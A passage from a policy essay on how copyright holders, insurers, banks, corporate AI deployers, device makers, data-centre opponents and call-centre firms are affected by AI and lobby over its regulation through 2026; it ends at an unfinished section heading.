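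Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation* presented the vote as a victory for the creative industries. Those industries deserve part of the credit, because Tennessee's ELVIS Act gave an influential Republican a local reason to oppose the ban. Without Tennessee's music industry, a five-year ban might have passed. But Cruz could probably have satisfied musicians with a better-worded exemption if they had been the only opponents.

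The coalition's task was also easy in one respect, because its members only had to agree on what to delete. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said afterwards that the harder question was "What is it that we do want?" The industry and the White House have since tried other routes to preemption.

### Voices and faces

The creative industries largely agree on one proposed federal law, the NO FAKES Act, which Blackburn cosponsors. It would give everyone a property right in their voice and likeness. Online platforms would have to remove AI-generated imitations that the person had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, and in mid-July it was awaiting a vote in the full Senate (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee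 Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*).

Civil liberties groups are the main critics. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship while failing to address the real privacy harms. AI developers have been more supportive, and OpenAI and YouTube endorsed the version introduced in 2025. The bill would cost developers much less than a duty to pay for training data, which probably helps explain its progress.

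### The British fight

British rights holders also stopped a change they feared but did not get the law they wanted. In December 2024 the government asked for views on four options: leave copyright law alone, require licences for all training, allow training on any work, or allow it unless the owner opted out. Ministers preferred the opt-out, but only 3 per cent of more than 10,000 respondents supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). People chose whether to respond, so the figure is better evidence of how well opponents organised than of public opinion.

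Opponents then tried to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other matters. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, proposed that AI companies be required to disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Lords' amendments would also have given the data protection regulator powers to enforce this, according to BCLP's *Getting the balance right?* (2025). Elton John told the BBC that letting companies use the works without such a rule would be "thievery on a high scale".

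The government lost five votes in the Lords, but its large majority in the House of Commons kept rejecting the amendments, and the bill passed without them on 11 June 2025. The Lords instead got a commitment requiring the government to assess the economic impact of its options within nine months, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK Data (Use and Access) Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025).

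The government published the assessment and a longer report on 18 March 2026, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced that it no longer had a preferred option. That was a gain for rights holders, but the government has not replaced the opt-out plan. In August it was still considering whether to require disclosure, according to its reply to Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*. In October the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to ask which minister was now responsible for the subject, and about a consultation on digital replicas that ministers had planned for the summer (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). At the end of November, actors including Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet asked for a right to object to AI copies of themselves (Inquisitr, *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights*, 2026).

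Existing British law may give copyright owners less protection than they hoped. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. It lost most of its remaining claims in 2025 and brought part of the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* explains.

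### Settlements and licences

During the lobbying, many owners accepted private payments. The largest came from the authors' case against Anthropic. Judge Alsup had ruled that training on books was fair use, but that downloading millions of them from pirate sites to build a library was not. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work when infringement is deliberate. For about 500,000 books, Anthropic could have owed from $375 million to $75 billion.

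Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and a court gave final approval in July 2026. The Copyright Alliance calls it the largest copyright settlement in history. But the sum was less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's $183 billion valuation in September 2025, when the settlement was announced. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that bought and scanned every book would owe the authors nothing more. The settlement therefore discourages developers from using pirate sites but gives them little reason to train less.

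Licences pay for future use as well. Companies rarely publish the terms, so most of the sums below come from press reports.

| Owner | Developer | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250m over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services (2024) |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | $5,000 a book for three years, shared equally with the author (2024) |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20m to $25m a year (2025) |
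| Warner Music | Udio, a music generator | Settlement and licence, sum undisclosed (2025) |
| Disney | OpenAI | Announced a licence for more than 200 characters and a plan to invest $1bn in OpenAI (2025) |

The Disney announcement is unusual because the copyright owner planned to invest in the developer. A studio that owned part of an AI company would lose money if strict rules reduced the company's value. Licence fees create a similar but weaker conflict of interest, much as the tobacco settlement gave American states a financial interest in cigarette sales.

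### Whether owners who signed lobbied less

No study seems to have compared companies' lobbying before and after they signed. Such a study would be difficult because trade associations do much of their lobbying.

The available evidence suggests that one licence rarely ends a company's opposition to AI developers in general. News Corp signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024, then made legal claims against the search company Brave in July 2026 for allegedly selling News Corp articles to AI companies. Warner Music settled with Udio in November 2025. In August 2026 its publishing arm, Warner Chappell, joined Sony Music Publishing in suing Anthropic, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* (2026). The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon while suing OpenAI.

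A publisher may bring a lawsuit like these simply to get another licence. In October 2026, publishers' associations in several countries also objected to new commercial terms from Meta and urged lawmakers to act, and Meta delayed the terms (Copyhype, 2026). The associations represent many publishers, so their lobbying does not show what publishers with licences would have done alone.

A company that has licensed its work to an AI developer still has reason to lobby for stronger copyright law. The deal covers only that developer, and a stronger law would raise the price of the next deal.

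To make private deals easier, the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 asks Congress to consider letting copyright owners negotiate with AI companies as a group without breaking competition law. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the framework also asks Congress not to interfere with the courts' decision on fair use. Collective bargaining would stop a developer from playing owners off against each other, but if the courts rule that training is fair use, the owners will have little to bargain with.

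### What they ask for and what they have won

The industries' demands fall under four headings.

| Demand | Main proposals | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | American bills that would make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted work | Congress has passed none; Britain has dropped its preference for an opt-out |
| Payment | Compulsory or collective licences | No new American or British law; money comes from deals and settlements |
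| Disclosure of training data | The TRAIN Act in Congress; the Lords' amendments in Britain | The European Union and California require summaries |
| Control of voice and likeness | The NO FAKES Act; a British personality right | Tennessee, California and some other states have laws |

Organisations representing actors, musicians and authors support the TRAIN Act, which would let copyright owners inspect training records to find out whether a developer had used their work. The European Union and California already require summaries of training data, but these are much less detailed, and a novelist could read one and still not know whether a model was trained on her books.

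Rights holders elsewhere have also been better at preventing new exceptions than at winning new duties. Hong Kong's government dropped a proposed exception for AI training in July 2026. Germany and ten other EU countries have asked the European Commission to propose stronger protection (Copyhype), but this has not yet become law.

Most of these rules would do little about the gravest risks from AI, such as models that help people build weapons or that escape their operators' control. Likeness laws do address a narrower danger, the use of cloned voices for fraud. Disclosure rules would reveal which novels a developer copied but not what its model can do. Payment at current prices is a small cost for a large developer, though it could keep out smaller competitors. A strict consent rule might slow training if enough copyright owners refused, but publishers that sell licences to AI companies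 would have little reason to refuse.

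## Insurers and banks that bear the cost of AI failures and attacks

Insurers and banks pay for damage involving AI, unlike publishers, which lose sales to it. An insurer may have to pay when a customer's AI system injures someone or gives ruinous advice. Banks must defend against attackers who use AI, and they bear many of the losses when attacks succeed. In 2026 many insurers prepared to stop covering AI, while banks spent more on security and complained about the cost.

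### How one fault becomes thousands of claims

Insurance works best when losses are limited in size and hit different customers at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1m in a given year. The insurer expects ten claims, totalling $10m. If the losses are independent, it will almost never face more than twenty, so holding $20m is enough to keep it safe.

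Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and the only danger is a fault that harms them all at once. The expected loss is still $10m a year. But on average the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1bn in the other, so it needs access to fifty times as much money.

Many unrelated companies rely on the same few models. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that one defect could cause losses at thousands of them. A single company can also produce a cluster of claims. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could pass a run of faulty goods before anyone noticed.

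Insurers also have little data for setting prices. The AI-related losses that Allen lists range from 812 Canadian dollars, over a false answer from Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5bn that Anthropic agreed to pay authors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that the abilities of AI agents, which act with little supervision, seem to be growing faster than their reliability. Past claims may therefore be a poor guide to future ones.

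Customers know much more than insurers about how they use AI. The companies that take the most risks have the most reason to buy cover, and may become more careless once they have it. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied nine standard tests of insurability to generative AI. It judged that the technology failed three outright and clearly passed only one.

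### Removing AI from the policy

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered many AI losses by default. Insurers call this "silent AI". In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes what each one removes from a general liability policy.

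| ISO form | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the cover for products and completed work |

The first form excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, and Lyons expects disputes over how broadly such wording applies. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed a broader exclusion for claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover because someone accused it of using AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

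Allen reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of insurers' requests. But insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, and AIG, which filed for one, said it had no plans to use it. In July a vice-president at Verisk, ISO's parent company, told Jergler that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting the new forms. An insurance lawyer pointed out that strict exclusions make a policy harder to sell, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for AI. It is unclear how many businesses have lost cover, but the number could rise, since Verisk is also considering exclusions for AI agents.

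John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, objected in October that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI will often be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. For example, if a factory machine injures a visitor after an AI system planned its maintenance, the factory and its insurer could argue for years about whether AI was to blame.

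Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover on sale. Doyle also said there had been very few claims so far. Allen cites figures showing that American lawsuits over generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, but from a low base, and not every lawsuit leads to an insurance claim. Insurers seem to be withdrawing mainly because they fear future losses, not because they have already suffered large ones.

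### Who pays instead

An exclusion usually leaves the loss with the company that uses the AI model, and that company can recover little from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Allen says that Anthropic and others offer similar terms. The main exception is copyright, where several developers promise to cover their customers' legal costs.

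Suppose a company pays $200,000 a year for a model that gives its clients bad financial advice, and compensating them costs $20m. Under terms like OpenAI's, the company could recover at most $200,000 from the developer. If its insurance excluded AI, the company would have to pay the other $19.8m itself.

Some specialist insurers cover AI, but usually for limited sums. Armilla offers up to $25m per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50m. AXA XL sells an add-on to its cyber policy that covers companies' own generative models, but not their use of outside services such as ChatGPT.

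Companies that deploy AI without insurance have a reason to demand rules. They could ask for laws that make developers pay for faulty models, or for safety tests that would persuade insurers to return. Datamation's *Insurers to Pull Back From AI Liability Coverage* expects insurers' AI exclusions to put pressure on lawmakers, and notes that mid-sized firms cannot cover large claims themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* suggests that stronger safety standards could satisfy both insurers and their customers.

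But deployers could just as well ask for protection from lawsuits, or for public money, as Dutch homeowners did when climate change threatened their foundations. They could also use less AI, which would reduce the danger a little without a new law.

Exclusions also shift losses from a few dozen insurers to thousands of deployers. Most of these deployers will never have a large claim and will probably do little unless an association already acts for them. Many companies may not know they have lost cover until they make a claim. The pressure is probably strongest where a lack of cover blocks a sale, such as when a hospital will buy only from insured suppliers.

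### Allen's plan to bring insurers back

Allen thinks a lack of insurance could restrict AI almost as severely as strict regulation. In September 2026, he made four proposals to help insurers cover AI.

He would start with a national database of AI incidents. Companies would report most incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as American pilots report near misses, but would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Insurers could then estimate how often AI fails and how much a failure costs.

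Next, federal and state officials would agree on how broad exclusions should be and identify what businesses can no longer insure. They would also set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI, as Lloyd's of London required its insurers to do for cyberattacks from 2019. Some insurers would respond with new exclusions, but their customers would at least know whether they were covered.

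The third proposal is a government backstop for catastrophic losses, modelled on American nuclear insurance. An industry report that Allen cites suggests private insurance might cover roughly the first $500m, and an industry-funded pool the next tens of billions. The government would pay only for losses above that.

Finally, governments would license independent bodies to check AI systems against safety standards. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows up to five such bodies in a voluntary pilot starting in July 2027. Companies that passed the checks could use the result as evidence if they were sued. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, paid for Allen's research.

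The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that there is much of a problem to solve, arguing that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a separate market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and did little to make customers improve their security. Allen replies that those insurers lacked incident data and independent checks, which his plan would supply. That is plausible, but better information would not stop insurers from competing on price.

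Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would choose the bodies that check them. He compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated. Allen answers that the new bodies would need a public licence, and that the Connecticut and Ohio bills forbid the bodies' staff to own shares in the companies they check. Neither safeguard removes the main worry, because a strict checker could still lose customers to a lenient one.

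Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risked their own money on a developer's safety. But enough cover is hard to find, and OpenAI had reportedly obtained only up to $300m by October 2025. If the law required no more than that, insurance would pay for very little of a catastrophe. Some developers might be unable to buy much more, so a much higher requirement could limit development.

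Allen aims to help businesses adopt AI faster, so more insurance would not necessarily mean less danger. The backstop is the riskiest part because it would move the largest losses to taxpayers, giving insurers and deployers less reason to demand limits. The industry pool could have the opposite effect if developers had to pay into it. Each developer would then lose money when a rival's model failed, and might support stricter standards for everyone.

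### What insurers have lobbied for

There is little sign that any insurer or trade body has campaigned for limits on AI developers, though some may have raised the subject privately or in obscure consultations. Their visible lobbying concerns rules on insurers themselves.

In December 2025 the InsurTech Coalition complained in *Opposition to the Proposed "Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) that the proposed model law duplicated existing rules. In March 2026 APCIA and RIIF (2026), two insurance associations, told a Rhode Island senator that a bill on health insurers' use of AI was too broad and might unintentionally affect other insurers. APCIA is also one of the associations that backed oil companies in the Boulder climate case.

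The closest thing to a request for action on AI risk in general is the July 2026 industry report that Allen cites. Its 37 authors included people from AIUC, the broker Aon and the insurers QBE and Generali. They recommended a voluntary incident database and sketched the layered backstop. Researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic also contributed, so it would be odd to count the report as insurers opposing developers.

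Insurers have fought for safety rules before. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* reports that American insurers founded a road safety institute in 1959, which rated how well cars survived crashes and lobbied for airbags. When the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, State Farm challenged the decision and won in the Supreme Court in 1983.

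Car insurers had decades of claims and knew that airbags would reduce them, whereas AI insurers have few claims and know of no comparable safety device. AI insurers can also leave the market more easily, since most states require drivers to buy insurance but no law requires a company to insure its chatbot. If losses mount and the causes become clear, insurers that still cover AI may start to push for safety rules, as State Farm did with airbags, but those that have excluded AI will have much less reason to do so.

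### Why stronger models cost banks money

A model that finds software flaws can help a bank repair them or a criminal exploit them. The bank has to fix every serious flaw because an attacker may need only one. Anthropic's Mythos, released to selected organisations in April 2026, found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers. Allen cites an estimate that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack fell from over two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026, so a bank can no longer leave repairs until the next scheduled update.

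AI also makes attacks cheaper. Criminals used to need a skilled team for a complicated attack, so many targets weren't worth the wages. If AI does most of the work, banks and their smaller suppliers can expect more attempted attacks.

The next large expense for banks may be replacing the encryption that protects payments and accounts. They were already preparing to do this because future quantum computers might break it, and regulators had set a deadline of 2035, or 2031 for the most important systems. In late November 2026, the US National Security Agency said that technology companies had announced discoveries posing a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Katharine Braddick, the Bank of England's top banking supervisor, warned British lawmakers that the danger once expected from quantum computing "may be a risk arising from frontier AI".

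At an event in November 2026, soon after a major outage in JPMorgan's consumer business, the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, compared using advanced AI for cyber defence to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". The Financial Times first reported the remark on 6 December, citing people familiar with the matter (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Jamie Dimon Says It's Like "Buying A Fire Extinguisher From The Arsonists"*). Executives at two other large banks told the newspaper they shared his resentment.

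The consultancy BCG estimates that replacing encryption in a hurry would cost the world's banks $25bn, compared with about $12bn for an orderly change, which they would have to make anyway. The extra cost of about $13bn is less than half of the $27.3bn that JPMorgan alone spends in a quarter, so large banks could easily absorb it.

BCG's figure leaves out the cost of repairing other flaws and of successful attacks. One executive at a large American bank expected the upgrades to cost more than AI would save, according to *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of the newspaper's report. If that proved true of most banks, AI would be a net loss for them, and they would have a much stronger reason to want limits.

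Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company by citing steps that were "pro-safety and commercially costly", according to Wisevoter's *JPMorgan's Dimon Likens AI Protection to Arsonist's Extinguisher* (2026). One was delaying Mythos to allow more work on cyber defence. The delay probably helped defenders, but banks still had to pay for their own repairs.

### What regulators asked of banks

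In July 2026, the European Central Bank gave banks until 31 October to fix weaknesses in their defences against AI-enabled attacks. The order also covered the European units of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, according to *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026).

By October, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the two central banks feared AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected. A senior executive at a large European bank worried about major damage within six months.

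The Federal Reserve and two other American agencies mostly asked questions about whether banks used Chinese AI, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. These details come from unnamed sources, and the agencies do not seem to have set a deadline like the European one.

All these demands applied to banks, not to the AI developers, over which bank regulators have little direct power. The demands raise banks' costs, which gives banks a reason to want developers to share the burden. They may also lead banks to ask for lighter rules on themselves, as regulated companies usually do.

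### Why banks have not turned on the developers

In June 2026 banking groups were asking the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to drop a rule about cyberattacks, according to Pape (2026), in *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*. The rule requires listed companies to disclose serious breaches publicly, generally within four business days of deciding that they are serious. Pape writes that the groups were also urging Congress to keep a law on sharing information about threats confidentially.

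If banks share their losses only in private, the public and Congress cannot easily see how much damage AI is doing, though there is a reasonable argument for secrecy because news of a breach can help other attackers. Banks also have to reassure their customers, and a bank that publicised the danger to win regulation might frighten its own depositors. Mills (2026), in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"*, reports that large banks were planning for a catastrophic attack while stressing that they had seen no hack affecting customers' money.

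Their quarrel over customers' AI agents involves both safety and profit. Some people give an agent their bank password to let it manage their money, and JPMorgan and other banks have begun to block this access. An agent might make payments its owner never approved. It might also move savings to a bank that pays more interest, and one economist has warned that many agents doing this at once could cause a bank run. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that banks should let customers choose what their agents may do. As with stablecoins, a rule that banks want for security could also protect their deposits.

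JPMorgan belongs to a new council of AI deployers. *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026) reported in August that Dimon was trying to unite companies around shared safeguards while banks used AI more widely. He has not called for a halt to AI. "You can't stop it," he said in Chicago in October, adding that companies would have to manage it.

Banks also depend on the developers for protection. Large banks tested Mythos early, which gave them time to find flaws before attackers did. A bank that campaigned against Anthropic might worry about losing early access to the next model, even if Anthropic never threatened to withhold it. One bank's chief executive told the Financial Times that the bank had switched to cheaper models for almost everything except fixing the weaknesses that the leading developers' models had exposed.

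## Companies that buy AI and companies that lose business to it

On 19 November 2026, seven large American companies launched America's AI Deployer Council. The members are FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. They are AI deployers, which buy models from developers and use them in their own business. In an open letter, they complained that corporate America had "so far been left out of the conversation" on AI policy (Mills, 2026, *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy*).

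### What the deployers want

The council's clearest complaint is that AI developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to the companies that use their models. John Bailey, an adviser to the council, told Mills that this leaves those companies out even though they have to manage the risk. An airline that lets an AI agent approve refunds, for example, would want to know at once if criminals had tricked the same model elsewhere.

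Requiring developers to tell customers about faults in their AI would probably make it somewhat safer, because they would lose sales over problems they can now keep quiet. The public would benefit less if deployers kept these reports confidential, as banks prefer to do with news of cyberattacks.

Bailey also worries about a "kill switch". If a released model caused a serious incident and was abruptly shut off, companies that had built it into critical systems could face new dangers. He has a point, since a hospital or an airline cannot replace a model overnight. But withdrawing a dangerous model quickly is one of the few emergency measures available, and the more businesses depend on the model, the more of them will object. Deployers could reduce the problem by keeping a second developer's model ready. It is unclear whether the council would accept a shutdown power that required some notice.

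The council's members criticise how Washington makes AI policy but are enthusiastic about AI itself. Bailey said that deployers and developers both had to do better at "surfacing the real benefits" to a sceptical public. Fortune ranks JPMorgan among the top ten large American companies by use of AI. Pfizer is new to the same ranking, according to *From Pfizer to UPS, the newest members of the AIQ 75* (Kell, 2026).

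Deployers have yet to see much of what they hope to gain from AI. Almazora cites a survey in which bank executives expected AI to cut their expenses by 4.5 to 5 per cent over two to three years, but only 11 per cent of the banks could measure any savings so far. If the savings never arrive, deployers will have less reason to defend the technology.

Jamie Dimon is assembling a larger coalition around shared safeguards. He began inviting companies in July 2026, building on the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which JPMorgan helped set up. By early August more than 40 had joined, including banks and companies in power, telecoms and transport. They want to compare how they use AI and coordinate with federal regulators. Neither group has publicly asked for limits on what developers may build.

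Broader business associations have mostly taken the developers' side. According to Just Security, the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, supports federal preemption of state AI laws, as do Google and OpenAI. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce objected to ten AI bills before New York City's council. In its testimony, Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, the Chamber criticized the bills for definitions broad enough to cover customer service software and for penalizing violations of standards that have not been written yet.

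The Chamber also told the council that routine business tools do not pose the same risks as "frontier or high-impact AI systems". That position is compatible with regulating developers, provided their customers are exempt. Companies that used derivatives won a similar exemption after the financial crisis, but they also helped the banks weaken some of the remaining rules. Companies that deploy AI could likewise help developers weaken rules if they expect developers to pass on the cost of regulation.

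### Phone and computer makers

AI developers also compete with other industries for supplies. Their data centres need huge numbers of memory chips, which phones and computers need too. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available memory capacity.

Phone makers shipped 255.3 million phones in the third quarter of 2026, 22 per cent fewer than a year earlier (IDC, *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026*, 2026). IDC expects shipments to fall by 14 per cent in 2026 and by another 12.6 per cent in 2027, to 953 million, the lowest since 2012 (Gangwar, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, 2026). It also forecasts an 11.2 per cent fall in computer shipments in 2027, with no relief until late 2028, even if demand for AI cools (Hunt, *Think PC prices are bad now?*, 2026).

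Phone makers can pass on much of the higher cost of memory to buyers, so falling shipments need not reduce the industry's revenue. IDC expects the average phone price to rise by about 29 per cent in 2026. If shipments fall by 14 per cent, the total value of phones sold will rise by about 11 per cent (0.86 × 1.29 = 1.11). It should rise by roughly another 2 per cent in 2027. Profits may still fall, because memory takes a larger share of that revenue than before.

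The damage falls mainly on makers of cheap phones. IDC expects them to sell about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down 353 million from 533 million in 2025. IDC's percentages imply a smaller fall for the whole market, about 315 million, so sales of more expensive phones should rise slightly, partly because higher prices push some models over the $200 line. Customers will also pay more. In August, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, forecast an average price of $581 for the year, 27.6 per cent higher than in 2025, which implies about $455 in 2025. IDC now expects $682 in 2027, about 50 per cent more than in 2025.

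No large phone or computer maker seems to have responded by campaigning for limits on AI. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents many of them, instead signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), alongside free-market groups and other technology associations. The association signed in January, before the worst of the shortage, but device makers have other reasons to stay on good terms with the AI industry. Samsung makes phones but also memory chips, and it profits when chips are scarce. Dell sells laptops and servers for AI.

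If device makers did lobby, they would probably ask for subsidies for new memory factories. The new factories would make phones cheaper and also let AI developers build more data centres.

### Other users of electricity

Data centres can raise electricity prices for factories and shops on the same grid, especially if a utility builds power lines for a data centre that never opens. In Ohio, Walmart and the Ohio Energy Group, which represents industrial customers, responded by joining a settlement with the utility AEP Ohio, the state's consumer advocate and others. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed it. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved the settlement's terms, under which a large new data centre must pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity it says it needs, for up to twelve years, even if it uses less.

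AEP Ohio later reported that data centres' requests for power had fallen from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the abandoned requests were probably speculative, so construction may have fallen much less. Still, a rule that other electricity customers wanted in order to limit their bills seems to have made data centres harder to plan.

Developers can weaken this opposition by paying more. In 2026 President Trump issued a proclamation that technology companies "must pay for the full cost" of the energy and infrastructure their data centres need. If they do, nearby factory owners will have little reason to object, and developers will still get their computing power.

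### Data centres on the ballot

Residents have opposed data centres much more forcefully than businesses have. On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests on the issue, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*.

| What voters did | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 |
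| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, public votes or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a measure that favoured data centres | 13 |
| Rejected a review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Seven of the 13 rejected measures were also non-binding, so nine of the 41 votes had no direct legal effect. Campaigners may also have put measures on the ballot mainly where they expected to win. But an October poll by Bowling Green State University suggests that opposition to new data centres extended well beyond those towns. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that the poll found 71 per cent of Ohioans in favour of a temporary ban.

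Some candidates for statewide office also campaigned against data centres. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". In Texas, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium until legislators could pass restrictions. Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, gaining a net total of at least 262 state legislative seats, so these candidates might have won without mentioning data centres.

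Voters who opposed data centres worried about water, noise, land and strain on the grid. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also stresses utility bills and pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been campaigning about for years. Several of the people leading the wider backlash had never been politically active. The Miami Herald's *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum* describes Bart and Amy Snyder, Indiana farmers who learned that a data centre would be built 300 yards from their home and use more than four million gallons of water a day. Bart Snyder sued to stop it and funded a campaign to unseat three county officials who had supported it.

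Mancur Olson's theory helps explain why neighbours organised and phone buyers did not. The noise and the falling water table affect a few hundred households badly, while the memory shortage costs a billion customers a little each. A local vote also takes little time, and the town can often stop the project without help from Congress.

A single town's ban on data centres does little to make AI less dangerous, because the company can build somewhere else. Many bans, or a moratorium in a state as large as Texas, could slow the growth of computing power and so the training of larger models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres. It would apply to careful and careless AI developers alike, and would not affect data centres already running.

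### Businesses whose service AI replaces

Call centres are among the businesses most exposed to AI. Worldwide call-centre employment grew for more than a decade until December 2023 and has since fallen by 5.3 per cent, according to the workforce data firm Revelio Labs (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, 2026). The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though this does not prove that chatbots caused it.

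The Philippines, one of the largest call-centre countries, seems to be an exception. Its industry association counted about 60,000 extra workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Both figures can be right, because the Philippine total includes other outsourced office work, and companies may be moving calls to cheaper countries while employing fewer people overall. The association also has an interest in telling clients and investors that business is good.

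Even where AI takes over calls, the call-centre company may not lose out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 1,000 agents, revenue of $36m and costs of $30m, for a profit of $6m. It lays off 400 agents and replaces them with software that costs $3m a year, and its total costs fall to $21m. It could then cut its prices by 20 per cent, take in $28.8m and make a profit of $7.8m. It would be worse off only if competition forced its prices down by more than 25 per cent, or if clients bought the software directly from an AI developer.

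Shares in Teleperformance, the largest call-centre company, fell sharply in February 2024 after the payments firm Klarna announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. A year later, Teleperformance was planning to invest up to €100 million in AI partnerships. Klarna began recruiting people again in 2025 because the quality of its service had suffered.

Outsourcing and software companies have followed a similar course. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest outsourcing company, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 per cent of its staff. It attributed the cuts to a skills mismatch rather than to AI, but soon announced plans to build AI data centres. Salesforce, an American software company, sells AI agents for customer service and uses them itself. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the agents had let him cut its support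 staff from 9,000 to about 5,000.

A company like Salesforce could lose customers if AI developers begin to sell the same service directly. But it also needs the developers' models to compete, and a similar dependence kept makers of nicotine gum quiet about tobacco. It is therefore more likely to ask for fair access to models than for limits on them.

The workers who leave have fewer options. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the call-centre workers who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Those jobs may also be exposed to AI.

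### What unions and professions have won

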